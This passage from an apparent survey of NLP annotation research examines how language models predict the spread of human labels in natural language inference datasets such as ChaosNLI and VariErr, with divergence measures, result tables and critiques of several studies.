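VariErr's annotators also reviewed all the explanations for a pair together, so the person who withdrew the neutral label for the pair about human misery may have been persuaded by another annotator's argument. To measure this influence, researchers could have annotators review their own explanations alone, then alongside everyone else's. Labels they withdraw in the first review are probably slips. If they withdraw a label only after reading the other explanations, it needs a closer look, because they may have noticed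 a mistake or just given in to the majority.

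## Estimating the spread of human labels from a few explanations

ChaosNLI's 100 labels per pair measure disagreement much better than five labels do, but collecting that many for a large dataset would be very expensive. Several studies have therefore tried to predict how 100 people would split across the three labels, using labels and sometimes explanations from only four or five people.

### How far a prediction is from the real shares

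The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the predicted share, then

KL = Σ p · ln(p/q),

summed over the three labels. A perfect prediction scores 0, and there is no upper limit. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose entailment, 30 neutral and 10 contradiction, while a model predicts shares of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Then

KL = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.05) = −0.173 + 0.208 + 0.069 ≈ 0.10.

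KL is a poor way to score a prediction based on a handful of votes. If three of four annotators choose entailment and one chooses neutral, the predicted share for contradiction is 0, and KL is infinite because ten people in the larger group chose it. Adding one imaginary vote for each label changes the prediction to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 and reduces KL to less than 0.01.

The total variation distance avoids this problem. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted shares. For the model's prediction above it is 0.20, which means that 20 of the 100 people would have to change their label to make the prediction right. The tables below give this distance as misplaced votes per 100.

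Four votes are a weak baseline on this measure too. An estimate from four people drawn at random from the population in the example would misplace about 26 votes per 100 on average, through sampling error alone.

### Four human explanations in the prompt

In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 341 MultiNLI pairs that each have four explanations in VariErr and 100 labels in ChaosNLI. They gave each pair to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B as a multiple-choice question, with the letters A, B and C standing for the labels. One prompt contained only the pair. Another added the four explanations, and a third also ended each explanation with "so I choose" and the annotator's label. The researchers included the labels because the models sometimes mistook phrases like "do not mention", which support neutral, for signs of contradiction.

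To get a distribution from a model, they took the score s that it gave each letter as the first word of its answer and converted the scores into shares:

q_j = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ).

They set the temperature τ to 20 (a higher τ makes the shares more equal) and averaged the results over all six ways of assigning letters to labels. They also tried the explanations one at a time and all together, in every order.

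Much of the apparent uncertainty comes from the temperature τ used to convert the model's scores into probabilities. In one pair, the premise is that Krugman's column will be called The Dismal Science, and the hypothesis is "Krugman writes novels". Mixtral scored entailment 5.9, neutral 6.3 and contradiction 43.3. Contradiction's probability is 76% with τ = 20 but almost 100% with τ = 1.

For this pair, two annotators had chosen contradiction and two neutral. Chen and colleagues added the annotators' explanations one by one, using a simpler conversion and a prompt that presented them as the model's own comments. The share for contradiction was 78% with no explanations. It fell to 61% after the explanation that Krugman is a columnist and doesn't write novels, although this supports contradiction. With all four explanations, contradiction had 34% and neutral had 50%. The final shares are reasonable,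 but evidently something besides the content of the arguments affected them.

They also tested the predicted distributions as training data. They further trained a RoBERTa model, already trained on MultiNLI, on the 341 pairs and tested it on 629 other ChaosNLI pairs. The table shows each model's results with the better way of presenting explanations, which was one at a time for Mixtral and all together for Llama 3.

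| Source of the distribution | KL | Misplaced votes per 100 | RoBERTa's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI's 100 labels | 0 | 0 | 65.0% |
| One third for each label | 0.364 | 35.0 | – |
| MultiNLI's single label | 9.288 | 43.5 | 60.3% |
| VariErr's labels | 3.604 | 29.6 | 58.9% |
| Mixtral, pair only | 0.434 | 34.2 | 47.2% |
| Mixtral, explanations | 0.310 | 29.0 | 50.5% |
| Mixtral, explanations and labels | 0.217 | 23.2 | 57.6% |
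| Llama 3, pair only | 0.231 | 26.0 | 53.5% |
| Llama 3, explanations | 0.226 | 25.8 | 60.8% |
| Llama 3, explanations and labels | 0.212 | 24.5 | 61.0% |

The best predictions misplaced 23.2 votes for Mixtral and 24.5 for Llama 3, compared with 29.6 for VariErr's labels alone. KL fell much more sharply, from 3.604 to about 0.2, mostly because the annotators' shares contain zeros. Even without human input, Llama 3 was more accurate than the four annotators' labels, and adding their explanations without the labels improved its prediction by only 0.2 votes.

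The experiment has no prompt with the four labels but without the explanations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in the last row for each model comes from the explanations and how much from the labels.

A prediction's distance from ChaosNLI was also a poor guide to how useful it was for training a classifier. Mixtral's best predictions were closer to ChaosNLI than Llama 3's but produced a worse classifier. Explanations hardly changed Llama 3's distance but raised its classifier's F1 by seven points. One likely reason is that Llama 3 gave every label a share close to one third, so a small change could alter which label had the largest share.

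Chen and colleagues therefore recommend adding distance correlation, which measures whether pairs with similar human distributions also have similar predicted ones. A model that gives each label a probability of one third on every pair scores 0. With explanations and labels given one at a time, Llama 3 scored 0.80 and Mixtral 0.71, and Llama 3 also had the higher F1. But the best F1 in the table from a model's predictions is less than a point above the 60.3% from MultiNLI's single labels, which is too small a difference to establish with 629 test pairs.

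### Model-written explanations with human labels

Explanations cost more to collect than labels, so Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, had models write them. Llama 3 and GPT-4o listed every explanation they could for each label of the same 341 pairs. The researchers then selected explanations in two ways:

- With human labels as a guide, they took one explanation for each vote. If three annotators chose entailment and one chose neutral, the prompt contained three explanations for entailment and one for neutral.
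- Without human labels, they took one explanation for each of the three labels.

The comparison between human and model-written explanations is well matched because both prompts contain the same human labels. The last column gives the average over the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, the out-of-domain test. The figures for Llama 3 differ slightly from those above because the researchers changed how they converted and averaged the scores.

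| Source of the distribution | KL | Misplaced votes per 100 | RoBERTa's F1, ChaosNLI | RoBERTa's F1, Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr's labels | 3.604 | 29.6 | 59.4% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3, pair only | 0.259 | 28.4 | 52.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3, human labels and explanations | 0.238 | 26.9 | 61.6% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3, human labels, its own explanations | 0.234 | 26.6 | 62.6% | 35.1% |
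| Llama 3, its own explanations, no human labels | 0.295 | 31.0 | 57.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, pair only | 0.265 | 28.9 | 52.1% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, human labels and explanations | 0.187 | 22.3 | 61.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, human labels, its own explanations | 0.192 | 22.6 | 59.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, its own explanations, no human labels | 0.252 | 27.5 | 56.1% | 31.4% |

Replacing the human explanations changed the distance by less than half a vote. The classifiers performed about equally well, with human explanations slightly better for GPT-4o and slightly worse for Llama 3. BERT classifiers trained on the same predictions gave similar results, with F1 scores of 55.6% and 54.4% for Llama 3 and 55.2% and 55.1% for GPT-4o.

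Human labels remain necessary. Without them, Llama 3's predictions were worse with explanations than without, and GPT-4o kept only a small part of its gain. Zuo and colleagues found that a model will usually argue for all three labels, and one argument for each label can't show how many people would accept it. But the method works with ordinary labels. When Chen and colleagues used MultiNLI's five original votes to select Llama 3's explanations, RoBERTa's F1 reached 64.5%, close to the 65.3% from ChaosNLI's 100 labels and better than the 60.7% from the five votes alone.

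The out-of-domain results only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that modelling the spread of labels makes classifiers more robust. On Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa improved from 27.0% with ordinary MultiNLI training to about 35%, but random guessing would give about 33%. The dataset consists of pairs that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so a classifier can improve from 27% to 33% just by losing the habits that the writers exploited. VariErr's labels alone gave RoBERTa 34.5%, so explanations added at most 1.3 points. Explanations helped BERT more, raising its average from 29.3% to between 31% and 33%, which is still no better than guessing.

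### Whether reasoning improves the spread

Longer reasoning about a pair might help a model account for more of the ways people could read it. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on all of ChaosNLI with seven open models trained to reason before answering. It measures each model's label distribution before and after the reasoning and scores the predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is related to KL but stays finite when a label's share is zero.

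Reasoning brought six of the seven models closer to the human distributions on both the MultiNLI and SNLI pairs. The average JSD fell from 0.085 to 0.078 on MultiNLI and from 0.134 to 0.121 on SNLI. Accuracy rose for every model on SNLI, from 66% to 77% on average, but fell for five of the seven on MultiNLI.

The researchers then gave each model reasoning that the other models had written. If the text determined the result, different models with the same text should give the same answer. They used analysis of variance to measure how much of the difference in results was due to the text and how much to the model reading it. On MultiNLI, the text accounted for 99.5% of the differences in accuracy but only 8.7% of those in JSD, while the model accounted for 83.3% of those in JSD. On SNLI, the text accounted for 98.6% of the differences in accuracy and 22.2% of those in JSD.

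They conclude that the reasoning determines which label a model finds most likely, while the model's prior leanings determine how it divides the remaining probability. The 99.5% figure for accuracy is less surprising than it looks, because the reasoning usually ends by stating an answer, which the next model only has to repeat. When they kept only the first half of the MultiNLI reasoning, it explained 4.3% of the differences in accuracy, compared with 65.2% when they kept the first nine-tenths.

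The result for JSD may partly reflect the conversion of scores into shares. Models differ in how large their scores are, so the same conversion gives some of them flatter distributions regardless of what they read. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with a second conversion, but that one also depends on the size of the scores. The percentages also describe small differences. After the seven models did their own reasoning, their JSD on MultiNLI ranged from 0.072 to 0.083.

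Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared 60 set-ups on three tasks. Models were worse at predicting disagreement when they used the kind of reasoning learned from problems with checkable answers, while simple step-by-step reasoning helped models trained on human feedback. The January 2026 study doesn't directly contradict this, because it compared the same reasoning models before and after they reasoned. Answering immediately is unfamiliar to such models, and one got only 44% of the MultiNLI pairs right when it did so.

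The length of a model's reasoning may still indicate how much people disagree. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that models reasoned longer about items on which people's judgements of likelihood varied more, with a correlation of up to 0.50. Pooling the answers of all the models gave a closer match to the human distribution, but people matched one another more closely.

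### Imitating individual annotators

Models can also predict a label distribution by imitating the individual annotators who produce it. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (May 2026), Chen and colleagues trained models to label and explain pairs as each of VariErr's four annotators would. The classifier that identified these annotators from their writing came from the same study. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 300 of VariErr's pairs, and used 100 for choosing settings and 100 for testing.

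They compared three approaches. Prompting gave the model 50 of an annotator's answers and a written profile of that person's habits. Fine-tuning trained a separate set of added weights on each annotator's 250 to 280 answers. A third method, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), continued from the fine-tuned model by contrasting the annotator's answer z⁺ with a colleague's answer z⁻ to the same pair. It minimizes

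L = −ln σ(β · [r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)]),

where r(z) is the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since fine-tuning, β is 0.1, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Both answers had to have the same label, so the model could learn only from differences between the explanations.

Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested single answers by comparing each imitation with the four annotators' real answers and picking the most similar one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A classifier trained on the annotators' own writing tested groups of answers by estimating the probability that the imitated annotator had written them.

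| Model and method | Same label as the annotator | Judge picks the right annotator | Classifier's probability for the right annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no information | 47.2% | 23.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3, prompting | 54.5% | 28.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3, fine-tuning | 63.8% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3, CAPO | 62.7% | 32.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.2, no information | 31.5% | 26.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2, prompting | 41.2% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
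| Llama 3.2, fine-tuning | 51.2% | 28.2% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.2, CAPO | 51.2% | 29.7% | 92.4% |

Fine-tuned models reproduced habits that are easy to recognize across many answers, but a single answer was barely recognizable. The judge assessed 400 answers per method, giving a standard error of about 2.3 points, so CAPO's advantage over fine-tuning could be due to chance.

Llama 3.2 also shows that a model can copy an annotator's style without predicting their labels. Hong and colleagues report that three of VariErr's four annotators chose neutral for more than half of their labels, and the fourth chose it for 44%. Always answering neutral would therefore match the annotators about as often as the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 did.

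Some imitations do capture the annotator's reason. For the premise "He's a bad lot" and the hypothesis "He's a dishonest person", the annotator explained that bad people can be honest or dishonest. The CAPO model gave the same reason, while the fine-tuned model wrote that the man could also be a good person, which misses the annotator's point. Two people who assessed 50 samples also ranked CAPO first, fine-tuning second and prompting last. But the study covers only four annotators, and each new one would need hundreds of explained labels, so imitating annotators isn't yet a cheap substitute for asking more people.

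### Whether matching shares mean matching reasons

A model's prediction can match the spread of human labels without reflecting people's reasons for choosing them. The best evidence comes from a further experiment in *A Rose by Any Other Name*. One person read 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for 100 sentence pairs and judged whether each explanation described the sentences correctly and gave relevant support for a label. Chen and colleagues then replaced many of the human explanations in the prompts with model-written ones that this person had either approved or rejected.

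The rejected explanations worked at least as well as the approved ones. Llama 3 misplaced 27.4 votes per 100 with approved explanations and 27.1 to 27.3 with rejected ones, compared with 27.5 with human explanations. The researchers suggest that the rejected ones helped because they were more varied. The differences are too small to show an advantage, and another reader might have approved different explanations. Still, if explanations a person considers bad lead to the same distribution, the distribution can't be evidence that the model used good ones.

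The content of the explanations did matter to some extent. Replacing human explanations with ones written for other pairs but supporting the same label made the predictions clearly worse. Many of the fine-tuning and prompting experiments lacked this same-label control. The result shows that an explanation has to be about the right pair, which is a much lower standard than being a person's actual reason for choosing the label.

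The question couldn't be answered from the label shares even if they matched perfectly, because annotators can choose the same labels for different reasons. Riedler and colleagues found that annotators who kept their label after seeing a photo often changed their reason, which leaves the distribution of labels unchanged.

In the pair about George Stephanopoulos, annotators disagreed about both the size of his following and its cause, but a model could predict how their labels divided by considering only the size. A stricter test would change the premise to say that thousands of pundits side with him. Annotators who had doubted the size should then reconsider their labels, while those who had doubted the cause should keep theirs. A model that had captured both reasons should predict the new division as well as the old one.
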